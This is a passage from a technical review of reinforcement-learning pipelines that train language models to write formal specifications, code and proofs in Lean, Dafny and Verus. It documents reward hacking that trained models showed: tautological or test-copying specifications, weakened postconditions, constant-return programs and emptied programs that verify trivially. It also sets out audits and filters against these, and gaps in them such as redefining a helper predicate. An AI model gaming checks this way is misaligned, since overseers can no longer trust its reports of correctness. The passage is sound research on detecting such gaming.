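That takes too much compute to do for every rollout, so training leaves the proofs out. The model writes the precondition, both postconditions and the theorem statement, and puts a placeholder where the proof should be. Tests run only the precondition and the executable postcondition. In principle the model could write a good executable postcondition and a poor declarative one, and during training only language-model judges guard against this.

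Each LeetCode problem comes with about nine test cases: valid inputs with their correct outputs, invalid inputs, and valid inputs with wrong outputs. A language model proposes wrong outputs that target a possible flaw in a weak postcondition, such as requiring a feasible answer but not the best one. Running the reference solution confirms that its output differs from the proposed one.

### A reward in six stages

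Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 19,500 examples of writing and repairing specifications and code. They then used reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. Writing a specification and writing code are separate tasks, and in the code task the model receives a finished specification.

A specification goes through six stages in order. Its reward depends on the first stage it fails:

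| Stage | What makes a specification fail | Reward | Share of 27B rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | no usable Lean file | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compilation | Lean reports an error | 0.1 | 29.2 |
| Test execution | a test gives the wrong verdict | 0.2 | 17.0 |
| Test alignment | the tests differ from those supplied | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Non-tautology | it computes the answer with an algorithm | 0.1 | 7.7 |
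| Overall quality | a judge finds a condition missing or wrong | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| None failed | | 1 | 24.7 |

The last column covers the whole run, including attempts to repair earlier failures. The missing 3% received one of the special values described below.

The intermediate values help because the fine-tuned models rarely passed every stage. No rollout passed them all in 37% of the 27B model's specification groups and 47% of the 9B model's. A pass-or-fail reward would have given no training signal in those groups, a problem Re:Form's subset reward also had. With the six stages, rollouts still received different rewards in about 87% of those groups.

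A specification that passes all its tests but turns out to be tautological gets a reward of 0.1, less than a specification that fails a test. Wang and colleagues call a specification tautological when its postcondition itself solves the problem. For the subsequence problem, the postcondition might scan the array once with three counters and require the result to equal the last counter. This is different from a clause that is always true, like those in Re:Form's verifier-only run.

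Such a specification can be complete, since it fixes one output for every input, and it will pass every test if the algorithm is right. But a proof would show only that two algorithms agree. To check the specification, a reader also has to work out whether the algorithm solves the problem, which is what the specification was supposed to establish.

The low reward for tautological specifications matters because training compares rollouts within a group. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight specifications fail to compile, six fail a test and two are tautological. If a tautological specification earned 0.3, those two would have the highest reward in the group, well above the mean of 0.1625, and training would make them more likely. At 0.1, they would fall below the mean of 0.1375. Wang and colleagues recalculated the advantages on their recorded rollouts. At 0.3, tautological specifications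 had a positive advantage in groups where nothing passed, while at 0.1 their mean advantage was negative in every group.

Enumerative specifications have a milder fault and receive a reward of 0.4. They state the right condition but apply it to a list of candidates that they build themselves, as `special_check` does with the subsets of positions. This is acceptable in the executable version, but in the declarative version a reader has to check that the list is complete. The evaluation accepts enumerative specifications, but they receive only partial credit in training. At 0.4, their advantage is positive when fewer than three of the 16 rollouts pass and negative otherwise. If they received the full reward, it would stay positive until 14 passed.

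Other rules close off shortcuts:

- A test counts only if it calls something the model defined. `#guard true` always succeeds and earns nothing, and a file with too few real tests gets 0.1.
- The reward is 0 if the model treats the tested inputs as special cases or excludes a tested value from the precondition.
- Changing a supplied test leaves 0.1.
- Outside the two theorem statements, Lean's proof placeholder counts as a compilation failure, and so does adding an axiom.

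The crudest of these, special-casing or copying the tests, appeared in only 0.17% of the 27B model's specification rollouts and 0.08% of the 9B model's.

### What the trained models wrote

AuXSpec-Test is a set of 300 LeetCode problems kept out of training. With one attempt per problem, the 9B model's success rate rose from 10.1% after fine-tuning to 58.6% after reinforcement learning, and the 27B model's from 18.7% to 65.7%. Among the 27B model's otherwise accepted specifications, the share that were enumerative fell from 17.0% to 2.8% over the run, so the partial credit doesn't seem to have kept the model writing them.

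The next table adds VERINA, where the prompt can include or omit the test cases. The figures are again success rates for one attempt, in percent.

| Model | AuXSpec-Test | VERINA, no tests in prompt | VERINA, tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| AuXSpec 9B | 58.6 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 4.5 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| AuXSpec 27B | 65.7 | 84.5 | 91.9 |
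| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 42.1 | 85.1 |

The middle column is the best evidence that the models learned to read problem statements. In the last column, the model can adjust its specification to the examples used to score it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate doubles. Some of that improvement is legitimate, because examples can clarify an ambiguous description.

VeriSpecGen's 30B model scored 47.6% without tests in the prompt, but it started from an older base model than AuXSpec's. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their training on Qwen3-4B, the base of VeriSpecGen's smaller model. Their 4B model scored 6.9% after fine-tuning alone, far below the 30.3% of VeriSpecGen's, but 54.2% after 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of AuXSpec's advantage therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from better examples or a stronger base model.

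More sampling would not easily have raised the fine-tuned 27B model to the level of the version trained with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of AuXSpec-Test with 256 attempts per problem, while the reinforcement learning version solved 88.2% with eight.

### Training without the judges or the tests

AuXSpec uses the same language-model judges in its reward and in its evaluation on AuXSpec-Test. The trained models therefore had thousands of chances to learn what these judges accept, an advantage Claude Opus 5 lacked. The 9B model is slightly ahead of Claude on AuXSpec-Test but four points behind it on VERINA when the prompt contains no tests. The 27B model is ahead of Claude on both, so its lead does not come only from familiarity with the judges.

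Wang and colleagues also trained 9B variants with part of the reward removed. The table compares them after roughly the same number of training problems, again in percent for one attempt.

| Reward | Training problems | Specifications, AuXSpec-Test | Code, AuXSpec-Test | Specifications, VERINA, no tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,162 | 34.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| No judges | 4,556 | 20.0 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
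| No test execution | 4,111 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 65.1 |

Without judges, every specification that passed its tests received full reward. The success rate on AuXSpec-Test initially rose, reaching 35.8% at step 100. Then the model learned to restate the supplied test cases as the specification. By step 150, 58.8% of its specifications were tautological, up from 1.9% at step 50. The training reward kept rising, with 84.7% of rollouts accepted near the end, while the success rate on AuXSpec-Test fell to 20.0%.

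Part of that fall is due to the evaluation, because its judges are designed to reject tautological specifications. But the VERINA results show that the specifications themselves were also bad, because this model had learned to copy its tests. It passed 88.4% of the problems with test cases in the prompt and 52.0% without them, down from 63.4% without them at step 100.

The model can easily exploit the tests here because it sees all of them, including the wrong outputs. Kimi-K3, a much larger model, also saw the tests when Wang and colleagues used it to write the specifications for their dataset, and only four of 3,195 executable postconditions failed on the wrong outputs alone. Wrong-output tests still catch a trivial postcondition such as `ensures true`. But a model that has read three wrong outputs can easily rule out those three, so passing the tests is weak evidence that the postcondition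 rejects others.

The run without test execution is more surprising. Its code was much worse, because judges are poor at noticing wrong answers from a program, but its specifications were only about two points behind on VERINA. Each variant was run only once, so a difference that small means little. Still, the judges may have improved the specifications more than the tests did, even though Wang and colleagues present the reward as execution-based.

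One of these judges compares the specification with the problem statement and must support every complaint with concrete values, such as an output that the specification accepts but the problem forbids. Another looks for inputs on which the executable and declarative versions disagree. A complaint with an example is easier to check than a general impression of quality, but a judge can still miss an error.

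### Agreement between the two versions, and with the task

Because training omits the proofs, a model could have learned to satisfy the tests with one postcondition and neglect the other. To check for this after training, Wang and colleagues randomly picked one accepted specification for each problem that had any and tried to prove that its two postconditions agree. They succeeded for 251 of 253 specifications from the 27B model and 246 of 248 from the 9B model, 99.2% in both cases.

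Two of the paper's authors then compared 100 accepted specifications with the problem statements, without knowing which model had written each specification. They confirmed 90. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%.

All ten errors were in preconditions that admitted inputs the problem rules out. Some preconditions omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits, and others omitted a range of values or a structural property of the input. The agreement theorem can't reveal these omissions because it takes the specification's own precondition as given. The judges did little to prevent them either, because the one that reads the problem statement treats conditions on the input as belonging in the precondition but doesn't check that the precondition includes them. That leaves only a few tests on invalid inputs to catch the omissions.

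This is the opposite of the overly strong precondition that lets a program avoid difficult cases. A proof that covers too many inputs still covers all the inputs that the task allows. But a correct program may fail verification because of an input it was never meant to handle.

Tests on invalid inputs can introduce errors. While Kimi-K3 was writing the dataset, for five problems these tests rejected preconditions that had passed on the valid inputs. In four of the five, the supposedly invalid input was valid, and the system's repair made the precondition too strong.

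The AuXSpec-Test specifications also came from Kimi-K3, and all of them had passed the tests and the judges. One author reviewed the 300 problems by hand. Counting errors found by the reviewer or during the proof attempts, 14 had a faulty specification:

| How the error came to light | Problems |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Human review and a failed proof of agreement | 3 |
| Failed proof of agreement only | 2 |

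The first row contains the shared misreadings mentioned earlier. The last row shows why a human reader isn't enough. In one case, Lean parsed `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B` differently from how a person would read it, so the declarative postcondition looked right but rejected every output. The tests also missed this because they ran only the executable version.

Wang and colleagues corrected the errors and proved that the reference code meets its specification for all 300 problems. The trained models never had to write such proofs, so they had no incentive to choose a specification because it was easy to prove. For the same reason, AuXSpec doesn't show how these models would behave if their reward depended on proving their own code correct.

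## When one model writes the specification, the code and the proof

AuXSpec trains specification writing and code writing as separate tasks. A model that writes both together can make them agree with each other and still get the task wrong. Asked for Max, it might produce this:

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
  ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m == a[0]
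{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  return a[0];
}
```

The method has no loop, so Dafny verifies it without any proof annotations. On [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 3, but the right answer is 5.

Scores based on the model's own program don't detect the error. A pipeline like the one Huang and colleagues use would run the program on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], record 3 as the output, and change it to outputs it treats as wrong, such as 14, 100 or 5. The specification rejects all of them, so it gets a perfect score, partly for rejecting the correct answer. The table shows what results other checks would give.

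| Check | Where the expected behaviour comes from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | the model's specification | passes |
| Wrong-output tests | the model's program | full score |
| Mutants that behave differently | the model's program | specification rejects all |
| Proof that code and specification match | the model's program and specification | succeeds |
| Test that [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5 | the task | fails |
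| Re:Form's implications, with the weak candidate as reference | someone else's reading of the task | fail |

The same thing happens with any deterministic program that has an exact specification. If S = P, every output that the program doesn't produce lies outside S, so the specification rejects every wrong-output test. Every non-equivalent mutant has some behaviour outside P, so the specification rejects the mutant too. Neither score depends on the task's requirements.

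When someone else supplies the code, a model can improve these scores only by bringing S closer to P. When the model also writes the code, it can choose P, and the easiest choice is a program whose exact specification is easy to prove. The real Max needs three invariants, while the first-element version needs none. If a model gets the real Max to verify in 60% of its attempts and the first-element version in all of them, the wrong program gets the higher average reward. A rollout that pairs the correct specification with first-element code gets no reward, because verification fails.

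A little outside information is enough to expose the error. Even the weak candidate works as a reference, because being the first element doesn't imply being at least as large as the others. But the information has to cover a case where the two readings differ. A test on [5, 1, 2] would miss the error, because the first element of that list is also the largest.

### Weakened specifications in practice

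A model that controls its own specification can also weaken the postcondition or add preconditions. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of both and cite VeriEquivBench and a study of C programs as evidence that models produce such specifications.

VeriEquivBench is the clearer case of joint authorship, because the model starts from an English description. Its tournament program was a real example of the same problem as the first-element example, since the code and specification matched but solved the wrong problem. Zeng and colleagues also print a case where the specification was too weak. The task is to check a recorded route through a museum and report whether it is valid, uses a connection that doesn't exist, misses a checkpoint room or visits the checkpoints in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and specification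 together. Zeng and colleagues then asked Grok-4 to describe the simplest program that would satisfy the specification, and it described one that reports every route as valid.

Claude, acting as judge, gave this description 0 out of 100 for matching the task. The score is right, but the printed explanation compares the description with a task about mountain elevations, so this example doesn't show that the judge works either.

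Zeng and colleagues do not report how often specifications were too weak. Their figures mainly show how hard it was for a model to write the specification, code and proof together. With four attempts per problem, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of Clover's textbook problems. On VeriEquivBench's invented problems, it wrote syntactically correct Dafny 73.8% of the time but solved none of them.

The C study does give rates, but its models started with existing code and a statement of what it should do. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. Each function came in three versions, which gave its intended behaviour in English, as a formal specification, and as a formal specification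 with the extra details that VeriFast needs. The models could change both the code and the specification. At least two of the researchers compared each of the 2,727 outputs with its input.

| Intended behaviour given as | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Changed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal specification | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal specification with extra details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

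The models weakened 4% of the specifications overall. They almost never weakened a specification when they had a formal one to copy, but when they had to write one from English, they weakened 114 of 909, or about one in eight. Of the 116 weakened specifications, GPT-4o accounted for 56, Claude for 43 and Gemini for 17.

The one-in-eight figure is rough because the researchers often disagreed when they compared formal clauses with English. Their agreement on specifications was only fair by the usual standard (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38). They also classified each specification as a whole, so the counts don't separate weak postconditions from overly strong preconditions.

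"Equivalent" means only that the model preserved what it was given. One of the functions adds a value to the end of a linked list, but its description requires only that the input and the returned list contain no cycles. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy that description. A model that translated the description faithfully would count as having preserved the behaviour, even though its specification would include no requirement about the new value.

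Fan and colleagues found that the models had also altered the code in 246 outputs, or 9%. The edit caused a compiler error in 143 of these, but 102 had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if` statement. When one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can also make a proof succeed this way, by changing the program until it fits the specification.

The models in both studies wrote these specifications in response to prompts, with no reward for passing the verifier, so the rates are a baseline. A reward for verification would favour whichever of these edits made the proofs easier.

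### AlphaVerus: filtering translated programs

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) faced this problem early. Very little verified Rust existed, so they had Llama 3.1 70B translate programs from DafnyBench into Verus. The model wrote a new specification, code and proof for each program. If a translation compiled but didn't verify, a tree search tried successive repairs, favoring versions with more verified functions and fewer errors.

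Successful translations become examples in the prompts for the next round. A weak specification is therefore more harmful here than in a dataset that someone collects once, because the model may imitate it in later translations. The pipeline applies three filters before it keeps a program:

- **Rules.** String matching finds constructs that make verification meaningless. These include `assume(false)`, which lets Verus prove anything, a marker that exempts code from verification, and trivial preconditions.
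- **Comparison.** A language model reads the Dafny original and the translation and judges whether the specifications and algorithms match. It does this several times, and the pipeline discards the translation if enough of the verdicts are negative.
- **Exploitation.** A language model sees only the new specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the trivial program, the pipeline discards the translation.

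The exploitation filter resembles the prompt that Zeng and colleagues gave Grok-4, except that a verifier confirms the result. It would reject the vacuous candidate for Max, because a program that returns any constant satisfies it. It could also reject the weak candidate, because a Rust program can return the largest value of its integer type, which is at least as large as every element. The strong candidate would probably pass, because its only defect concerns the empty array and a program must still find the maximum of every non-empty array.

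The first-element specification would probably fail this filter too, but for a poor reason. One line of code satisfies it, but the same is true of a good specification for a task that requires the first element. A specification for the smallest element would pass, because satisfying it takes a real search. Detecting that the task required the largest element takes a check against something outside the translation, and only the comparison provides one.

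The comparison depends on the quality of the Dafny original. More than half of DafnyBench's programs failed Zeng and colleagues' equivalence test, so a faithful translation will often carry over a gap in the specification. The exploitation filter can remove the translation if the gap is large enough for a trivial program to satisfy the specification.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of their system in ablations and conclude that every component was necessary. Their main result comes from a different task, in which people had written the specifications. With the collected examples in its prompt, Llama wrote verified solutions to 33% of the problems in a Verus version of HumanEval. This shows that the examples helped the model write code and proofs, but it doesn't measure how good the model's own specifications were.

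### ATLAS: accepting the specification before writing code

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) settles the specification before a model writes the code, whereas AlphaVerus judges it afterwards. The pipeline starts from about 12,800 programming-contest problems, each with a Python solution and tests. For each problem, a language model writes a Dafny method signature, a specification and test cases. Once the pipeline accepts these, it freezes them, and a model then writes the code and proof. Bakšys and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where someone attempting a proof may not change the theorem.

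They adopted the rule because specifications often started out too weak, and the rounds of error correction weakened the postconditions further. Re:Form's reference specifications came from a similar repair loop.

Before freezing a specification, the pipeline checks it with symbolic specification testing. Besides lemmas like Lahiri's for correct and altered outputs, it tries to prove that the specification allows no other output at all:

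| Lemma | What Dafny tries to prove | What a successful proof means |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the specification holds for the test's input and correct output | it accepts this correct answer |
| Completeness by contradiction | any other output for this input contradicts the specification | it allows only the correct answer |
| Completeness by perturbation | the specification holds for an altered output | it is too weak |

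The first-element specification fails at the soundness lemma. For the test on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], Dafny would have to prove that 5 equals `a[0]`, which is 3.

The two completeness lemmas can produce opposite errors. A proof by contradiction covers all other outputs, but Dafny often can't find it without help, so a good specification may appear incomplete. With perturbation, a failed proof counts as a rejection, as it does in Lahiri's score, so a weak specification may appear complete.

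A language-model judge receives these results and gives feedback for the next attempt. A model also adds its own test cases to the ones supplied with the problem. A misreading of the problem could affect only the added cases.

Freezing the specification was awkward to enforce because even frontier models struggled to return only the code and proof when a specification had several helper functions or predicates. Bakšys and colleagues therefore let the model write out the specification again, and they then check it. Every method, function and predicate must have exactly the same `requires` clauses as before and keep all its `ensures` clauses, though it may gain new ones. The finished program must also verify and pass its tests.

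As described, this check would miss a change to a predicate that a clause uses. A postcondition such as `ensures IsSorted(result)` depends on how the program defines `IsSorted`. If the model kept the clause and redefined the predicate as `true`, the clauses would be unchanged, but any result would satisfy the postcondition. The tests wouldn't reveal this, because the code could still sort correctly. A predicate without its own postcondition would be open to this change. The predicate in the palindrome example that Bakšys and colleagues print has a postcondition that states its meaning, which protects it.

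The pipeline produced 2,751 verified programs. It succeeded on 47% of the easy problems and about 20% of the hardest, so the data leans towards easy tasks. The breakdown by difficulty adds up to 4,417 successes, so it seems to count something other than finished programs.

### Filtered data and strength rewards

None of these systems used a reward for specification strength to train a model that writes both the specification and the code. AlphaVerus filtered programs and put them into prompts, without changing the model's weights. ATLAS filtered programs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues describe SAFE, an earlier system for Rust, as another case of fine-tuning on verified outputs, and note that such training inherits the limits of its data. Fan and colleagues evaluated models but did not train any.

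The projects that did train on a reward for specification strength gave the model a narrower task. Re:Form, SpecRL and Zeng and colleagues' training run rewarded specifications for code that the model had not written. AuXSpec rewarded both specifications and code, but in separate tasks.

The difference matters because wrongly accepted specifications do more harm when the check is a reward than when it is a filter. SFT teaches the model to imitate the few that a filter lets through along with the good ones, but reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of them with every update. In AuXSpec's run without judges, this went so far that the model learned to copy its tests. The filters in AlphaVerus and ATLAS have not been tested under reinforcement learning.

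Bakšys and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by training it on ATLAS's data. Its score rose from 32.4% to 56.9% on DafnyBench, where the model only adds proof annotations to existing programs, and from 15.8% to 65.8% on DafnySynthesis, where it writes entire verified programs. The DafnySynthesis gain is more relevant to models that write the specification, code and proof together, but it is harder to interpret, because such a model could raise its score partly by choosing specifications that are easier to satisfy.

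### The cost of fixing the specification first

Wang and colleagues built their dataset in the same order as ATLAS, and they cite ATLAS to explain why. They freeze each component once it is accepted so that a later stage can't weaken the specification or fit it to the tests. Ma and colleagues also keep the specification fixed, but do so during training.

Freezing the specification prevents the model from adjusting it to suit the code, but adds no information about the task. A model that misreads the request can write the first-element specification before it writes any code, and freezing then preserves the mistake. Protection against such mistakes comes from the tests and judgements that the specification must pass before the pipeline accepts it.

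The drawback of freezing the specification is that a failed proof can no longer lead the model to improve it. When verification fails, the code may be wrong, an annotation may be missing, or the specification may demand something it shouldn't. A person would consider all three possibilities, but a model with a frozen specification can act only on the first two.

Suppose that the pipeline has accepted this specification for Max:

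```
ensures m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The specification correctly describes the maximum of every non-empty array, and it would pass any set of tests that left out the empty array. But no program can satisfy it, because an empty array has no element to return. Dafny's error message would point to the problem, and adding `requires a.Length > 0` would solve it. ATLAS's rule forbids that addition with good reason, since a model could also add a precondition to avoid handling certain inputs. Verification can't establish whether the clause corrects an oversight or avoids work, because that depends on whether the task allows empty arrays.

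An impossible specification produces no verified program, so the pipeline loses only one problem. A specification that is wrong but achievable can do more damage, and VeriEquivBench contains an example. For the museum task, Zeng and colleagues compare Claude's loose specification with one their pipeline wrote from the description before generating any code. The pipeline's specification is far more detailed and has conditions for all four results. They take the difference as a sign that current models can write specifications and code separately but not together.

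The detailed specification is wrong too. Suppose the checkpoints are rooms 0, 1 and 2, in that order, all the rooms are connected, and a visitor's route is 1, 0, 2, 1. For each pair of checkpoints, the specification requires some visit to the earlier one to come before some visit to the later one. The route passes, because 0 comes before the final 1, the opening 1 comes before 2, and 0 comes before 2. The specification therefore requires the answer "valid", although the visitor never passes through 0, then 1, then 2.

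A program that correctly rejects this route can't be verified against the specification. If the specification is frozen, a program can pass verification only by reproducing the specification's mistake. The pipeline might catch the mistake with enough tests, but one of them would need at least three checkpoints and a repeated visit.

AuXSpec's dataset gives some idea of how often such errors survive. After accepting the specifications for 3,037 problems, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree. The attempts exposed errors in 31 problems, about 1%, that had all passed the tests and the judges. In 19 cases the error was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never run. Wang and colleagues repaired the 31 problems and completed the proofs, but doing so required reopening components that the pipeline had frozen.

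That 1% covers only errors that make the two versions disagree, so it leaves out shared misreadings. It also comes from a pipeline with up to 18 rounds of repair for each component. With weaker checks at the start, more errors would remain for the proofs to expose, and freezing would do more harm.

Some systems forbid any change to the code or the specification. Fan and colleagues object that this severely limits what models can verify, because some programs can't be verified until someone strengthens a specification or changes the code. A typical case is a helper function whose specification is too weak for its callers. ATLAS handles this by allowing additional postconditions, which can only make the specification stronger and which the model still has to prove.

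Correcting a clause that demands too much requires weakening the specification, so no rule based on strength alone can both allow the correction and forbid the exploit. One option is to let a failed proof reopen the specification, but accept the revision only if it passes the outside tests and judgements again. The model could then correct the empty-array mistake if the task rules out empty arrays, but if the task allows them, a test on an empty array would block the same edit. None of these projects has tried this during training, where the model would have many chances to find weakenings that the tests don't cover.

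## Training on specifications the model may not change

Another option is to supply a finished specification with each task and reward the model only for the code and the proof. The specification comes from the dataset, whereas ATLAS froze specifications that a model had just written for the same problem. A submission that changes the specification earns no credit, so the model gains nothing by replacing the specification of Max with the first-element one or by adding `requires a.Length > 0` to avoid the empty array. But if the dataset's specification is weak, the model can still earn full reward for a wrong program.

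### A Dafny dataset with machine-written specifications

Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, uses problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises described in English. Bursuc and colleagues had turned these problems into Dafny tasks for their vericoding benchmark. A language model wrote the specifications by translating the informal descriptions into formal clauses, a process called autoformalization.

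Each task contains the English description, the Dafny specification, any helper functions the specification uses, and a method with an empty body. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 of these tasks, with eight rollouts per task, and held out another 265. A rollout received a reward of 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it failed a check for cheating, which compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring whitespace, and looked for `assume false` and other commands that bypass the proof.

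The average reward on the held-out tasks started at 0.022, peaked at 0.581 and ended at 0.539. The thesis's abstract reports a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are not pass rates, because programs that only compile also add to the average. If v is the share of programs that verify and b the share that only compile, the average reward is v + 0.1b. Since v and b together can't exceed 1, between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified at the peak, which shows that the model had learned to write programs that Dafny accepts.

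### Constant answers and leaked helpers

Tan then read the model's outputs for five held-out tasks, which the training run had logged at every evaluation. The outputs had become short and barely changed from one evaluation to the next.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model wrote a program that returns 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly accepted it.

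Another task asks for the area that remains on a farm. The postcondition requires the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that the same file defines as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model's whole program was a call to this helper.

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they have different faults. The Cowbell specification is weak and the model's program is wrong. The farm specification allows exactly one result for each permitted input, and the program returns it. That specification would get the highest score on any measure of completeness. It is a bad training task only because it leaves the model nothing to work out, and in this it resembles the tautological specifications that AuXSpec penalized.

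The model left every clause unchanged in both tasks, so the check for cheating had nothing to flag. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from such answers, and Tan presents the inspection only as a diagnosis.

### Training on the filtered tasks

For the next run, Tan started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept tasks with a faithfulness of at least 2, a difficulty of at least 1 and, apparently, a leakage of at most 1. (The printed rule lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage.)

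The filter kept 1,149 tasks, or 49%. It kept 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the others. The filter also removed tasks that were merely easy, so these figures don't show how many specifications were bad.

The table compares the two runs, each on its own held-out tasks. The ranges in brackets are the percentages of verified programs consistent with the average reward.

| Training tasks | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
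|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, unfiltered | 0.022 (0 to 2.2) | 0.581 (53.4 to 58.1) | 0.539 (48.8 to 53.9) |
| All sources, filtered | 0.003 (0 to 0.3) | 0.247 (16.3 to 24.7) | 0.097 (0 to 9.7) |

A model would average a reward of 0.1 if all its programs compiled but none verified, so the filtered run could have reached its final reward without verifying any program. Its reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 at the best checkpoint to 0.090 at the end, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the decline.

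The difference between the runs doesn't measure how much the first model had cheated. The filtered tasks were harder and came from more sources, and Tan had also changed the output format. But the comparison does show what training lost along with the easy rewards, namely many of the groups with mixed results that GRPO needs. If each of K rollouts verifies with probability p and the reward is pass or fail, the chance of a mixed group is

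$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With eight rollouts, a task the model solves in 10% of its attempts produces a mixed group 57% of the time, and a task it solves in 1% of its attempts produces one 8% of the time.

The same formula suggests that even a few weak specifications can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of the tasks have weak specifications, which the model meets in half of its attempts, and it solves the remaining tasks in 1% of its attempts. The weak tasks would then supply about 40% of the mixed groups early in training. Partial credit for compiling changes this figure, but the easiest tasks to exploit would still provide much of the early training signal.

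Tan made more progress on the filtered tasks with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had up to four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages between them. The share of held-out tasks it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan compares this with 9.7% for the earlier filtered run, but that figure is the average reward for a single attempt by a smaller model. Learning to repair failed proofs contributed little, since 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt.

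### Checking that the specification is intact

Ma and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Amazon Web Services, built a stricter environment for the same kind of training. Their model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, execute its program and submit several candidates, of which the best counts.

Every submission goes through an integrity audit with two parts. The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires its parsed clauses to match the original's exactly, so formatting changes are allowed. The submission fails if the model has weakened, strengthened, removed or added any clause. ATLAS's rule, by contrast, allows new postconditions. The proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept something without a proof, such as assumptions, axioms and directives that skip part of the program. It ignores any that the task's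 author wrote.

The specification check may have a gap. Ma and colleagues say it compares signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations, but they don't mention the bodies of functions that the clauses use. ATLAS's rule had the same omission. The pipeline removes some bodies for the model to fill in. The paper's main text lists only those of methods, constructors and lemmas, but its appendix also lists those of functions. If a postcondition depended on a function whose body the model had written, the model could choose what the postcondition meant. None of the printed episodes shows this happening.

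### A score that ranks honest failures above altered specifications

The score starts with Ω, the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the program meets. A proof obligation is a statement that the verifier has to prove, such as a postcondition or the claim that an array index is in range. When the model writes code, postconditions have the largest weight. The environment counts the obligations before the episode begins, using the task with its implementation removed, so a model can't raise Ω by adding invariants that are trivial to prove.

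If the three postconditions in the complete specification of Max are the only obligations counted, a correct program without the membership invariant has an Ω of 2/3, because the verifier proves two of the three. A pass-or-fail reward would give the same program zero.

The full score of a submission is

$$s = \Omega - 1\,[\text{audit failed}] - 3\,[\text{proof check failed}] + 2\,[\text{verified, audit passed}]$$

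Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Since Ω lies between 0 and 1, the ranges follow directly:

| Submission | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, specification and proof intact | Ω + 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | Ω | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification, whether or not it verifies | Ω - 1 | -1 to 0 |
| No submission | fixed | -1.5 |
| Failed proof check | Ω - 3 | -3 to -2 |
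| Failed proof check and altered specification | Ω - 4 | -4 to -3 |

An altered specification earns at most 0, while an honest attempt that makes any measurable progress earns more than 0. The two can tie only if the honest attempt has an Ω of 0, for example because its program doesn't compile.

The next table applies three rewards to a group of four submissions, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

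| Submission | Verifier alone | Verifier and audit, pass or fail | Ma and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, Ω = 0.8 | 0 (-0.58) | 0 (0) | 0.8 (+1.51) |
| Honest, Ω = 0.4 | 0 (-0.58) | 0 (0) | 0.4 (+0.30) |
| Verifies with an altered specification, Ω = 1 | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (0) | 0 (-0.90) |
| Does not compile | 0 (-0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (-0.90) |

With the verifier alone, training would favour the altered specification. Adding the audit to a pass-or-fail reward removes that incentive, but then this group provides no training signal. Training on the graded score makes both honest attempts more likely.

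One published episode shows why a failed audit must override the verifier's result. The model had to add proof annotations to a method that removes odd numbers from an array, and on its third attempt it submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. Ω was 0.4 and the audit failed, so the score was -0.6. On the next attempt, the model restored the original program, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

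Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. After training, the largest model's rate fell to nearly zero. Some of the early failures were harmless, since the audit also rejects changes to code that the model was supposed to leave alone. In one episode, the first attempt failed because the model had rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop.

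### Results on DafnyBench and SWE-Proof

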